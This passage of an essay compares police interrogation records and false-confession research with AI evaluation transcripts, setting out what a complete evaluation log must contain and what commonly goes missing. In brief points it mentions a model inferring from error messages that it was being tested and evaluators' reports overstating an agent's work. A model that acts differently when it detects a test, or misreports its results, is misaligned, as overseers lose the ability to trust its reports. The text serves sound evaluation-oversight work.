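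Police recorded only one of these interrogations in full, though people often summarize this research by saying that they recorded none. That summary is true of the first group, in which 22 of the 38 documented cases had a partial recording. The exception is in the second group, where police in California audio-recorded the whole interrogation of Johnny Williams. Officers falsely told him that they had him on surveillance video and that his DNA matched. He finally said "I guess I did it", but he could not describe what he had done. His is one of the four confessions without inside details.

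This case alone cannot show whether the officers avoided feeding the suspect facts because they were being recorded. They had said they wanted to see whether he could supply details of his own, so they may simply have been following their training.

The pattern has continued in newer cases. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke, which maintains Garrett's database, now lists 455 DNA exonerations. More than 100 involved false confessions, nearly all of which contained details that prosecutors had attributed to inside knowledge.

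The Innocence Project, which uses DNA testing to investigate claims of innocence, gives a much lower figure. By July 2020 it had found non-public facts in the confessions of at least 43 of 83 DNA exonerees who had confessed (52%). Part of the gap probably comes from what each source counts. Garrett's first study counted any confession with specific details about how the crime happened, and found such details in 36 of 38 cases. Detectives stressed that the details were secret or that other evidence confirmed them in only 27 of the 38 (71%). Contamination looks very common on either measure, but the claim that it affected "almost all" of the confessions depends on Garrett's broader definition.

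### How many exonerations involve a false confession

The two main American sources give very different figures for the share of exonerations involving false confessions. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989 – 2020)* reports 29% of 375 cases. The National Registry of Exonerations, which also includes people cleared by other kinds of evidence, reports 13%. Ankney's *False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* gives the registry's counts as 438 of 3,475 exonerations as of February 2024. In 2024 alone, the share was 15% (22 of 147), according to A&E Crime + Investigation, which uses the registry's data.

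The figures differ partly because they count different people. Kassin and colleagues note that the Innocence Project includes people implicated by a co-defendant's false confession, while the registry's 13% covers only people who confessed themselves. The 83 DNA exonerees who confessed themselves are about 22% of the 375, so the difference in who is counted explains a little under half of the gap.

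The type of crime explains some of the rest. DNA cases make up about 15% of all exonerations and tend to involve sexual assault or murder, according to the Innocence Project's *Research Resources*. False confessions are most common in murder cases, where there may be no surviving victim to identify the attacker and police have more need of a confession. But a gap remains even among murder cases. By the Innocence Project's figures, 63 of the 137 DNA exonerees convicted of murder (46%) had themselves confessed, compared with 23% for homicides in the registry.

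Garrett suggests another possible reason, which is that people who have confessed find it much harder to win exoneration without a DNA test. The registry may therefore be missing many false confessions in cases that left no DNA to test. If so, 13% is too low an estimate of how often wrongly convicted people have confessed. The DNA figure is too high because it comes from the kinds of crime in which false confessions are concentrated.

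### Convictions despite a recording

In 2008, police in Troy, New York, questioned Adrian Thomas about head injuries to his infant son. They recorded the whole interrogation on video, about nine and a half hours over two sessions. Officers told Thomas that the injury must have been an accident and that they would not arrest him. They threatened to arrest his wife. They also said that doctors needed to know what he had done to save the boy, who was already brain-dead. Thomas eventually said that he had thrown the baby onto a mattress, and he acted it out on camera. The trial judge did not allow an expert on false confessions to testify. The jurors saw the video and convicted Thomas of murder.

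In 2014, New York's highest court held in *People v. Thomas* that the confession was involuntary and ordered a new trial without it, in which a second jury acquitted Thomas. The judges could count the officers' statements on the video, including 67 assurances that the injury was an accident and 14 that he would not be arrested. They also found that every incriminating fact in the confession had come from the police.

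The recording did not protect Thomas at his first trial, but the appeal judges could examine it. Damon Thibodeaux, whom DNA tests later cleared, had no such record when he appealed his death sentence in Louisiana. He argued that a detective had fed him facts while the tape recorder was off. The courts upheld his confession as reliable "in the absence of proof to the contrary", which only a full recording could have supplied.

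Contamination can go uncorrected even when it is recorded. David Vasquez, an intellectually disabled man in Virginia, confessed to a murder in which the killer had tied up the victim with cord from her venetian blinds and hanged her. In the recorded part of his interrogation, Vasquez guessed that he had used ropes, then his belt, then a clothesline, before a detective told him it was the blind cord. When Vasquez said he had stabbed the woman, the detective shouted that he had hanged her, and Vasquez agreed. He pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the tape.

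These cases support the claim that a complete recording lets someone find the mistake later, but they weaken the stronger claim that it prevents wrongful convictions. AI evaluators can expect the same of a complete transcript, which lets others check the first readers' interpretation but does not ensure that the interpretation is correct.

### What selected cases can prove

Researchers find these cases by looking for proven mistakes, so the cases cannot show how often mistakes happen. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many innocent people police interrogate and how many of them confess, and nobody knows either number. The legal scholar Richard Leo told A&E Crime + Investigation that a false confession "may or may not be a low-probability event". Kassin and colleagues point out that the databases leave out people whom police or prosecutors cleared before trial, people who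 pleaded guilty to lesser charges and never had their cases re-examined, and innocent people who are still in prison.

Selection may also inflate Garrett's 94%. Every confession in his first study had survived a trial or a plea and later challenges in court. As he acknowledges, these confessions may have survived because they looked voluntary and reliable. A false confession with no accurate details is more likely to be discredited early, and the case then never becomes a DNA exoneration.

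Only one of the 66 false confessions was recorded in full. This would be unsurprising even if recording did nothing to prevent false confessions, because few police departments taped entire interrogations at the time. Among the 26 cases Garrett added in 2015, the average year of conviction was 1993, when Alaska was the only state that required complete recording. To detect an effect, researchers would need to know how many comparable interrogations police recorded in full and how many of those produced false confessions.

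Garrett could not use ordinary confessions as a comparison group either. A guilty person already knows the details of the crime, so we cannot infer from his confession whether an officer also disclosed them. Garrett adds that we cannot determine from his cases whether recording prevents more false convictions than it discourages true confessions. Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides who is guilty and knows what each person was told.

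## Experiments and field comparisons of summaries with recordings

Researchers who stage a crime can also record the questioning without the officer's knowledge, then compare the officer's report with the recording. Psychologists have used such comparisons to learn what summaries omit and whether the missing parts would change a reader's mind. They have also studied how recording affects police and suspects, and how a recording can mislead viewers.

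### What officers leave out of their reports

CONCEPT Professional Training's *Examining the (In)accuracy of Police Reporting and Interrogation* summarizes the most direct test, which Kassin and three colleagues ran in 2017. The 16 participating officers, from a large police station in the northeastern United States, had an average of 16 years in law enforcement, and most estimated that they had conducted more than 100 suspect interviews. Each officer inspected the scene of a staged theft, interrogated two innocent men about it and filed an incident report. The researchers secretly recorded the 32 sessions and used the recordings to check the reports.

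The officers made frequent errors of omission in their reports. They understated their use of confrontation, hints of leniency, false evidence and maximization, in which an interrogator exaggerates the seriousness of the offense or the strength of the case to frighten the suspect. Such a report can be accurate in every sentence and still give the impression of a calm conversation.

In the second part of the experiment, 96 undergraduates read a short outline of the case. Each then read one officer's report, read a verbatim transcript of one session, or listened to the tape of one session. Students who read a report thought the officer had applied less pressure than students who read a transcript did. They were also more likely to judge an innocent man guilty.

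This experiment cannot show that transcripts make readers more accurate, because every suspect was innocent. Anything that made the students more lenient would also have made them right more often. A transcript might have made them just as lenient toward guilty suspects. Testing this requires including guilty suspects, as Kassin and two other colleagues did three years later.

The researchers also tried to influence the officers by telling each of them that one of the two men had acted suspiciously on learning that police would question him. This had no significant effect, but with only 16 officers the study could easily have missed a modest one. We still don't know whether officers write less complete reports about people they already suspect.

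Omissions in a report can carry over into court. The Federal Rules of Evidence let an officer consult his own report to refresh his memory while testifying. If he bluffed about a fingerprint and left the bluff out of the report, reading the report will not remind him of it.

Reports on witnesses have similar gaps. Researchers checked 13 US investigators' notes of a witness interview and found that 98% of the information in the notes was accurate, but the notes omitted 68% of the information in the interview. The investigators wrote down mostly the witness's answers and neglected their own questions. Their later reports contained more than the notes, presumably because the investigators added details from memory, but still left out 40% of the crime-relevant information. The reports also did not show which questions had produced which answers.

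These figures show that checking a summary for mistakes is a poor test of whether it can replace the full record, because it doesn't catch omissions. A supervisor who checked each line of those notes against the interview would have found almost nothing wrong. A similar check of a system card could find every number correct even if the text omits how the evaluators prompted the model.

Police in England and Wales tape interviews, but lawyers and courts have often relied on written summaries of the tapes. John Baldwin and Julie Bedward examined these summaries in the early 1990s and found many of them poor. The linguist Kate Haworth has since studied how interview evidence changes as it passes from tape to transcript to courtroom. A lawyer who distrusts a summary can ask for the tape, which is a great advantage over the old American practice of relying on notes. But readers have few reasons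 to distrust a summary that omits the interviewer's questions, so they may not ask.

### Why the questions go missing

People tend to remember the meaning of a conversation better than its wording, and they are especially bad at remembering how an answer came about.

John Dean's testimony about his conversations with President Nixon is the best-known example. Dean, Nixon's former White House lawyer, described the conversations in detail during the Watergate investigation, before the public knew that Nixon had taped them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared two of Dean's accounts with the tapes. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), reviewing research on memory for conversation, write that Dean was right about the fundamentals, although his memory was distorted, self-serving and wrong in many details. Dean dated a conversation about a million-dollar blackmail demand to March 13, 1973,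 but it happened on March 21. Nixon never said the words "a million dollars is no problem", but he did say that Dean could get the money and that he himself knew where.

This was good enough for deciding whether there had been a cover-up. But a dispute about a confession often depends on a narrower detail, such as whether the suspect or the detective first mentioned a knife. Memory is much less reliable for such details, even in people with no reason to distort the truth.

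Ceci and Francoeur, in *The accuracy of mothers memories of conversations with their preschool children*, describe an experiment in which mothers asked their four-year-olds about a play session that had ended minutes earlier in a room where the mothers were not present. The researchers told half of the mothers beforehand that this was a memory experiment and that they should try to remember the exact words. About three days later, they tested the mothers' memory of the conversation. The mothers remembered the meaning better than the wording, and had difficulty recalling how they had drawn the information out of their children. These instructions did not improve their recall on any measure. This makes it doubtful that telling officers to pay closer attention would much improve reports they write from memory.

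Notes taken during an interview can still misrepresent it. In 2000, Michael Lamb and colleagues compared professional interviewers' "verbatim" notes with recordings of their interviews with children who might have suffered abuse. The interviewers often left out what they themselves had said. They also presented details as volunteered by the child when their own questions had prompted the child to give them. Psychologists use the term "source-monitoring error" for remembering a statement but not who made it. Such an error can be serious in a child abuse case, because a detail that a child volunteers is much stronger evidence than one that an adult suggested.

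### Hearing a confession with and without the questioning

In *Facts Only the Perpetrator Could Have Known*, Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) staged the whole process of contamination, from the crime to an outside listener's judgment. They divided 118 students into 59 pairs, each with an investigator and a suspect. In 28 pairs, the suspect stole a $100 bill from a locked briefcase. The suspect first had to find a key hidden in a cup of office supplies and use it to open a filing cabinet, where a note gave the briefcase's combination. The other 31 suspects did unrelated chores nearby and knew nothing about the theft.

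The investigator then inspected the room with a list of the thief's steps and questioned the suspect by phone, asking five prepared questions and some of the investigator's own. Suspects had instructions to deny everything. An experimenter then told every suspect, guilty or innocent, to give a confession that would convince the investigator. The investigator called back and asked four open questions that revealed none of the important details.

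The researchers picked nine key details of the crime, such as the briefcase and the key. On average, 58% of the questions that investigators wrote for themselves contained at least one of these details. In the 45 interviews with usable recordings, investigators revealed an average of 4.2 of the nine. They revealed 4.5 to innocent suspects and 3.7 to guilty ones, which was not a significant difference. Innocent suspects included an average of 1.75 correct details in their confessions, compared with 7.2 for guilty suspects.

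Prosecutors in some of the exoneration cases built their arguments on only one or two correct details. Some innocent suspects also invented details, as people do in real false confessions. One claimed to be a janitor assigned to clean the room.

The investigators did not realize how much innocent suspects had learned from them. Innocent suspects rated their knowledge of the crime at 1.3 on a ten-point scale before the interview and 6.8 afterwards, but investigators gave similar estimates of how much guilty and innocent suspects had learned from them. The investigators were not good judges of guilt either, even though they had heard the whole conversation. They recognized 82% of the guilty suspects but also judged 45% of the innocent ones guilty.

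The researchers had expected investigators to give away more details if they were offered a reward. They promised about half of the investigators an extra $4 for obtaining a believable confession, but this group gave away fewer details than the others (3.2 against 5.0). It isn't clear why, since both groups said they were highly motivated. Still, the result shows that people reveal facts even without a reward for getting a confession.

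The design probably encouraged some of the leaking. Half of the questions on the prepared list contained crime details, although many of the investigators' own questions did too. Nobody told the students to withhold crime details, whereas detectives are trained to do so. The experiment also does not show how often pressure makes innocent people confess, because the experimenters told the innocent participants to confess.

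In a second experiment, the researchers played the recordings to 499 people online. Each person heard one suspect; 263 heard only the confession, and 236 heard the questioning first. They then estimated how likely the suspect was to have committed the theft. The table gives the average estimates.

| What listeners heard | Innocent suspects | Guilty suspects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession only | 84.0% | 85.3% | 1.2 points |
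| Questioning and confession | 73.9% | 89.2% | 15.3 points |

People who heard only the confession could barely tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Hearing the questioning lowered the estimate of guilt for innocent suspects by about ten points, or roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a small to medium effect. When listeners had to choose between guilty and innocent, the odds of calling an innocent suspect guilty were about a third as high among those who had heard the questioning as among those who had not (odds ratio 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.65).

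Estimates for guilty suspects did not fall. They should have fallen if a fuller record only made people more lenient, so this result resolves the doubt about the 2017 experiment.

Listeners who heard the questioning also heard the suspect deny the theft, so they may have been reacting to the denials rather than the leaked facts. The results for guilty suspects make this less likely, because those suspects had also denied everything and listeners still thought them guilty. An innocent person's denials may be more convincing, though, because he has no idea what the investigator is talking about. In two earlier studies by Alceste and other colleagues, people were less likely to judge a confessor guilty if the interrogator had mentioned the details first, which also supports the explanation based on leaked facts.

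The 499 listeners also heard only 29 different recordings, 16 of them of innocent suspects. If a few of those suspects sounded unusually lost during the questioning, they could account for much of the effect. The researchers had left out eight recordings in which suspects let slip some guilty knowledge. Those recordings might have shown that a full recording can also help convict someone who is guilty.

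Listeners who heard the full recording still thought it 74% likely that an innocent suspect had committed the theft. Alceste and colleagues describe the improvement as "not a return to a presumption of innocence". Learning where the details of a confession came from seems to only partly undo the effect of hearing it.

### How a camera affects police and suspects

In *Does video recording alter the behavior of police during interrogation* (2014), Kassin and others tested whether recording deters high-pressure tactics. In a midsized city police department, 61 investigators each inspected a staged crime scene and interrogated a male suspect. Half of the suspects had committed the mock crime. The researchers recorded every session but told only half of the investigators that they were being recorded.

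Officers who knew about the recording were less likely to use minimization, which means playing down the offense or offering excuses for it so that the suspect expects leniency. Suspects also thought these officers tried less hard to get a confession. This is fairly good evidence that recording can deter a tactic, because the officers who knew about it were chosen randomly. But the reported effect concerned only one of the several kinds of tactics officers used. All of the officers also knew that the crime was staged, so those in the comparison group may have been more careful than usual. If so, the experiment would underestimate the effect of a camera.

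A much larger trial on the streets of Washington, DC, gives less reason to expect cameras to improve behavior. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) covered 2,224 officers. The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on use of force, civilian complaints, other police activities and court outcomes.

The two results are compatible. A detective in an interview room has time to think about tactics, while an officer in a street confrontation may not. The Washington researchers also measured outcomes such as complaints, which would miss a subtle change in how officers talk to people. Still, the trial involved more than 30 times as many officers doing their real jobs, and its result is a reason not to assume that police will behave differently just because a camera is running.

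Police have worried more about the effect on suspects, who might refuse to talk on camera. In a 2019 study, Kassin and colleagues tested this with 122 real suspects in a small city, randomly choosing which ones to tell about the video recording. None of the suspects who knew about it refused to go on. They spoke as often and as much as the others, and were as likely to waive their rights and to make admissions or confess. Detectives rated them as no less cooperative. Fourteen months later, the researchers found no differences in how the cases had ended.

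This is stronger evidence than the departments' own impressions in Sullivan's survey, because the suspects were real and chance determined whether they knew of the camera. But the sample is small for ruling out an effect. If about 61 suspects knew of the camera and none refused, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 5%. The comparison of confessions is less precise. If roughly half of suspects normally make admissions, a study of this size would probably detect a drop of 25 percentage points but could easily miss a drop of 10. A police chief could reasonably conclude that recording will not generally stop suspects from talking, but not that it never prevents a confession.

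*Do body cameras affect the quality of victim-police interactions in field interviews* (Davis and Johnson, 2019) reports a randomized trial in which most crime victims did not notice the officer's body camera, and those who noticed it did not object to being on video. Davis and Johnson recommend letting officers stop recording in sensitive situations as long as they note the reason, and they expect officers to need this only rarely. Victims have less to fear from a recording than suspects do, so their reactions are weak evidence about recording interrogations. The recommendation to note a reason is more widely useful, because it lets a later reader tell a deliberate gap from a lost file.

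### How recordings mislead viewers

A complete recording of an interrogation can still give a distorted picture of it. In work that began in the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Lassiter and colleagues filmed each mock interrogation from three angles, showing only the suspect, only the interrogator, or both. Viewers who saw only the suspect thought the interrogation was less coercive than viewers who saw the interrogator did. In later studies, viewers were also more alert to the pressures behind a confession when the interrogator was on camera. The camera angle influenced even trial judges.

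The usual explanation is illusory causation, the tendency to see whatever one is looking at as the cause of what happens. If the camera points at the suspect, the confession seems to come from him, and viewers give less weight to the detective's voice on the tape. Police often point the camera at the suspect because he is the person they are interested in. Researchers therefore recommend an "equal focus" view that shows both people.

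Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, asked students and police investigators to judge ten prison inmates' confessions, half of them true and half invented for the study. Both groups were more accurate when they heard the confessions on audio than when they watched them on video. Seeing the speaker seems to distract people more than it helps them. Students generally did better than police, who were more confident and more inclined to believe the confessions. But none of the false confessions came from interrogations, so the study could not test whether viewers would spot pressure or leaked details.

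Video matters more when the dispute is about how police treated the suspect. The 2017 paper on police reports lists what even a perfect transcript leaves out: whether the suspect was handcuffed or sitting in a corner, how many officers were in the room and how close they stood, whether they had visible weapons, and whether they raised their voices. So a transcript may be better for tracing who first mentioned a fact, and video may be better for judging intimidation. An agency that keeps the video can use both, since it can always make a transcript from it.

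Video may also make a false confession harder to challenge. UCLA's opinion article *Can a jury believe what it sees* argues that a suspect declaring his guilt on screen has a powerful emotional effect, which a defense lawyer may not be able to undo even with good reasons to doubt the confession. The article still supports routine recording because it should make interrogations fairer. Its warning fits the mock-jury experiments, in which people often failed to discount a confession even when they knew about the pressure behind it. Some researchers have suggested having an expert witness help jurors interpret the recording, but this idea still needs testing.

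In a 2018 study, Alceste and colleagues also found that observers often thought a suspect was free to leave when the suspect did not feel free. A camera cannot record how free a suspect feels, and a viewer who sees an unlocked door may reasonably conclude that the suspect could have walked out.

A written summary can affect viewers even after they have seen the recording. Jones et al. (2017) asked whether people can disregard an inaccurate police report when body-camera footage contradicts it. Jones et al. think an officer is far more likely to include something false by mistake than to lie. Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled* describes an experiment on this problem in which all of the volunteers watched footage of an arrest, and some also received a police report falsely claiming that the arrested man had struck the officer and had a knife. The footage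 supported neither claim, but the report still misled volunteers, especially those who identified more strongly with the police.

This is a problem because agencies usually keep a recording and a summary together. A careful person can use the recording to correct the summary, but reading the summary can also shape what that person thinks they saw. When an outside reviewer checks a developer's claims against evaluation transcripts, it would be sensible for the reviewer to read some of the transcripts before reading the developer's account of them.

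### How far the results can be trusted

The best-supported finding is that people who summarize a conversation leave out much of what the questioner said. Researchers have found this among detectives questioning suspects, investigators questioning witnesses, professionals interviewing children, and mothers talking to their own children. Because several independent teams did the work, and their participants had very different reasons to remember accurately, a single faulty method or police dishonesty is unlikely to explain all the results.

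There is less evidence that people judge better when they have the full record. Most of it comes from the 2017 and 2020 experiments, both of which Kassin co-wrote. He also worked on the two camera experiments and the comparison of audio with video, and he and his co-authors have openly argued for mandatory recording. This doesn't make their results wrong. They randomly assigned participants, and they published their predictions for the 2020 listening experiment in advance. But a replication by researchers with no stake in the policy would be very useful, especially one with more officers and more recordings.

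The low stakes of the mock theft could bias the results in either direction. In a real case, an officer may write a more careful report because a defense lawyer will read it, but he may also have a stronger motive to leave out a threat or a bluff. The officers in the mock theft had little to hide, so their omissions probably reflect ordinary forgetting and report-writing habits. Real interrogations also last longer, which gives an officer more to forget.

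The experiments give good reason to think that the source of a fact is easier to find in a full record than in a summary, but they do not show that an unaided reader will find it among hundreds of pages. The listeners in the 2020 experiment heard a phone call short enough to take in at one sitting, and the leaked details were few and easy to notice. The jurors at Adrian Thomas's first trial had to absorb hours of video, and readers of an AI agent's transcript may face a similar task.

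## What a complete record of an AI evaluation session contains

One recorder can capture a whole police interrogation. An AI evaluation is harder to record in full because it runs across several programs, some on the evaluator's computers and some on the model provider's servers. None handles the whole session, so the evaluator has to decide in advance what to collect from each.

### Inputs, execution and outputs

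Kirgis and colleagues divide the record into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. Execution is the loop of model outputs and tool results. Outputs are the final answer, its grading and whatever ended the session. The table combines their scheme with the context that Dubois and colleagues consider necessary for interpreting a log.

| Part | What to keep |
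|---|---|
| Inputs | Task text and constraints; system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task); scaffold settings, such as tools and step limits; starting files and software; model version; sampling settings |
| Execution | Every model output in order; written reasoning; tool calls; tool results; error messages; sub-agents' work; messages from people; times and token counts |
| Outputs | Reason the session stopped; final submission; material the grader received; grader's instructions; grader's decision |

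The inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each supply instructions. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the benchmark's instructions called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's instructions encouraged it to return as much context as possible. A reader with only the benchmark's text might think the model had ignored its instructions.

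A complete record also includes the model's settings. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Many newer models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. If the evaluator leaves it blank, the provider's default applies. Defaults can differ even between models from one company. *Reasoning*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its Inspect software, lists the default as high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone comparing the two could mistake a difference in settings for a difference in ability.

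The record should also show both what the evaluator requested and what actually ran. Some OpenAI models reject a temperature setting, so Inspect drops it and issues a warning. When Mistral retired its Magistral models in 2026, requests for them began going to newer models, so a log that contained only the request would name the wrong model.

A complete record includes error messages, because they can affect what a model does. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, researchers discovered late that error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it. The model could therefore tell that it was being tested, and a reader could not have known this from a log that left out the errors.

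A complete record includes the grading because grading can go wrong independently of the model. A program that checks for an exact match may reject a correct answer because of its formatting, and a second model acting as judge may score the same answer differently from one run to the next.

Some readers need only part of the record. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the execution loop may be enough to show that an agent took a capable step, but deciding whether it cheated also requires the full instructions and constraints. Evaluators rarely know which questions people will ask later, so they have good reason to keep all three parts.

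### An invented session

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to find and fix the fault that makes an online shop sometimes charge customers twice. The agent spends forty steps on the shopping-basket code and finds nothing, so the evaluator stops it. The evaluator then starts a new session, adding a sentence to the instructions that suggests checking what happens when a payment times out. The agent opens the payment code, notices that the program sends a second request after a timeout, changes two lines and submits its work.

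The grader runs the shop's twelve automatic tests and requires at least eleven passes. The new code passes eleven and fails the test for double charging. The evaluator reports that the agent "diagnosed and repaired a payment fault".

If the record omits the hint, a reader will think the agent traced the fault to the timeout by itself. It may have needed the hint, much as Bruce Godschalk needed the detective to tell him about the window screen.

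Suppose an agent fails a task on an attempt that is then abandoned, and passes on a second attempt after receiving a hint. There is no evidence that it can do the task unaided, but if the record omits the abandoned attempt, the agent will seem to have succeeded on its only try.

If the record omits the grader's rule, the reader will assume that the shop has stopped charging people twice. It hasn't.

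Disclosing one of these items would correct one mistake and leave the other two. A complete transcript of the successful session would include the hint and the rule, but not the abandoned attempt, which was a separate session. So an evaluator also needs a list of every session started, including those that produced no result.

### What commonly goes missing

When an outside evaluator tests a commercial model, the model's written reasoning is often the largest gap in the record. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning, but users can get a summary written by a different model. On Anthropic's newer models, even the summary is off by default, and its field comes back empty. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries only for users who request them. Google's models also return only the final output by default and offer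 summaries on request, according to *Gemini thinking*.

The hidden reasoning can be most of what the model produced. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (about 86%) are reasoning. OpenAI reports this count but withholds the text, so an evaluator can at least record how much is missing.

If a transcript contains a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, that part is a summary record, even if the rest of the transcript is complete. Like a police report, it is a secondhand account that the reader cannot check against the original. The original reasoning might not be a reliable guide to the model's behavior, but that is a separate issue.

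A log should mark each passage of reasoning as full, summarized or withheld. Otherwise a reader may take a blank to mean that the model did not reason. Anthropic's responses contain an empty block when reasoning is withheld and no block when the model skipped reasoning. A log that keeps only readable text loses this distinction.

Anthropic and OpenAI can also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the user sends back so that the model can continue where it left off. The evaluator cannot read this copy, but it may still be worth keeping, since the provider could perhaps decrypt it during a later investigation if it still had the key.

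A record can also have gaps if it leaves out sub-agents, which are extra agents that a main agent launches to do parts of its work. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for reading long transcripts, analyzes a run in which an agent had to investigate a machine-learning question and write a research paper about it. The run generated almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the tokens, so a transcript of the main agent alone would have left out most of the run.

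Pilditch and colleagues found 922 instances of one agent session opening a file that another had written, but even the fuller log left the purpose unclear in 558 of them. They suggest that the software around the agents should also record the file versions, what each agent received when it opened a file, and what each sub-agent returned.

In the same run, the software condensed the main agent's working context eight times to make room for more text. After each of these "compactions", the model worked from a shortened version of its history. A log needs the original text to show what happened, along with each shortened version to show what the model still had available.

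Images are more likely than text to be missing from a record because they take up more space. This matters most for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Without the screenshots, the log lists the agent's clicks but doesn't show what was on the screen.

Abandoned runs often go missing because nobody thinks of them as results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the project that included the 13-million-token run. Agents had six days and $3,000 of credit to answer the research question of an unpublished paper. The researchers contrast this method with submitting AI-written papers to conferences. A developer could submit many papers and report only the acceptances, so one acceptance is weak evidence of how reliably the system does good research.

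Software for reading transcripts can introduce the same bias by accident. If a Transect user does not choose which attempts to analyze, the program selects the earliest successful one. Pilditch and colleagues warn about this default.

Finally, an evaluator can record only what passes between its own computers and the provider's. The provider may add instructions or change settings on its servers. For example, if a user switches reasoning on or off while the model is waiting for a tool result, Anthropic's service turns reasoning off for that request without reporting an error. DeepSeek currently runs one of its models at high effort even when the user asks for low. The evaluator cannot fill these gaps alone, but it can save each request's ID, which would help the provider find the matching entry in its own records.

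### The Inspect log format

According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, an Inspect log contains the task and model, the settings, the overall results, the token counts and any error that stopped the evaluation. It also contains a section for each "sample" (one attempt at one question), so one file may hold hundreds of evaluation sessions.

Within a session, each call to the model has its own entry. The fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* include the messages sent, the tools available, the settings, the output, any error and the number of retries. Another field shows whether the reply came from a cache of earlier replies, so a reader can tell ten fresh answers from one answer reused ten times.

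Some of Inspect's options permanently leave material out of the log. Images are logged unless the evaluator turns them off. By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that produce an error. The other calls still have ordinary entries, but a reader cannot check them against exactly what was sent and received. UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, the reference page for the software's main functions, also lists an option that controls whether Inspect logs the samples at all. An evaluator who turned it off would lose the sessions and keep little more than the settings and overall results.

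Other options only condense the file or change how people view it. Inspect stores a long passage once and points back to it wherever it recurs, so nothing is lost. It can also load short summaries of the samples, which leave out images, cut long metadata fields and reduce each score to just its value. These summaries help people find a session, and the full version stays in the file. But someone could export the summaries for a colleague and later treat the export as the complete record.

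If an evaluation fails, Inspect still keeps a log that records the evaluation's status, and a retry creates a new file without overwriting the old one. However, an evaluator who runs very many sessions at once may lose more of them in a crash, because Inspect then writes finished sessions to the file less often.

If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old and new values, along with the editor's name and reason. This resembles Delaware's rule that an officer must explain a missing recording in writing. The edit history helps prevent honest confusion but protects only weakly against tampering, because anyone who can write to the file can also change it without using the editing function. An evaluator who needs to rule out tampering should keep a second copy that nobody on the project can alter.

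### The cost of storing and the cost of reading

The 13-million-token run gives a rough idea of what complete records cost. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Each token takes up four bytes, about one byte per character of English text.
- Tool results, timestamps and formatting make the log five times as large as the generated text.
- The evaluator stores one uncompressed copy, without images, at 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month.
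- A model reads the generated text once, at $5 per million tokens.
- A person reads the same text once at 250 words a minute, with three words to every four tokens, and earns $100 an hour.

These are round figures, not supplier quotes. The second column scales them up to an archive of 100,000 runs of the same length. Most evaluation sessions today are far shorter.

| | One run | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
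| Generated text | 52 megabytes | 5.2 terabytes |
| Whole log | 260 megabytes | 26 terabytes |
| Storage for a year | 8 cents | $7,800 |
| One reading by a model | $65 | $6.5 million |
| One reading by a person | $65,000 | $6.5 billion |

Storing the run for a year costs almost nothing compared with the $3,000 of credit available to the agent. Compression would reduce the cost further, since UK AISI says Inspect's default format is about one-eighth the size of its plain-text format. However, one person would need 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks, to read the text of a single run.

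The storage estimate could be much too low if the log stores the same messages repeatedly. An agent's software normally sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step. If each step adds one page and the log saves everything sent, it holds *N*(*N* + 1)/2 pages after *N* steps, so a 1,000-step conversation takes up 500,500 pages instead of 1,000. Compactions and sub-agents keep real conversations shorter than this, but the growth is a big enough problem that UK AISI changed Inspect to store repeated messages only once. Together with better compression, the change made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller, and it saves more space on longer tasks.

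If the evaluator also saved a 10-gigabyte snapshot of the files and software on the agent's computer after each run, storing 100,000 snapshots would cost about $300,000 a year at the same price. It would usually be cheaper to keep instructions for rebuilding the starting environment, plus the files the agent changed.

The reading estimate is also simplified. A model that reads transcripts also produces text, which costs extra, and it may need several passes. In the Transect analysis, a model classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, reading up to three outputs on either side for context. People then have to check some of the model's work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that reading million-token transcripts repeatedly can be too expensive, but argue that an evaluator usually learns more from reading a few logs closely than from spending the same money on additional runs.

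Keeping full transcripts is useful even if the evaluator reads only some of them. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. They also suggest looking for cases such as successes that took suspiciously few steps or failures on tasks that should have been easy. The evaluator often cannot identify these cases until all the results are in, and can read them then only if the full transcripts were kept.

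## What researchers found by reading full evaluation transcripts

Several research groups have compared AI evaluation scores with the transcripts behind them. They found that some scores were much too high or too low, and that others did not show behavior a user would want to know about.

### An airline test with faulty tasks

τ-Bench Airline is a test of customer-service agents made by the company Sierra. The agent talks with a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written airline policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined the results of 13 models on this test, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

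The score they used, pass^5, estimates the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on every one of five attempts, averaged over all the tasks. It is stricter than an average pass rate, which makes sense for an agent that will handle the same kind of request many times. The formula is:

pass^5 = (1/*T*) × Σ [ C(*c*ᵢ, 5) / C(*n*ᵢ, 5) ]

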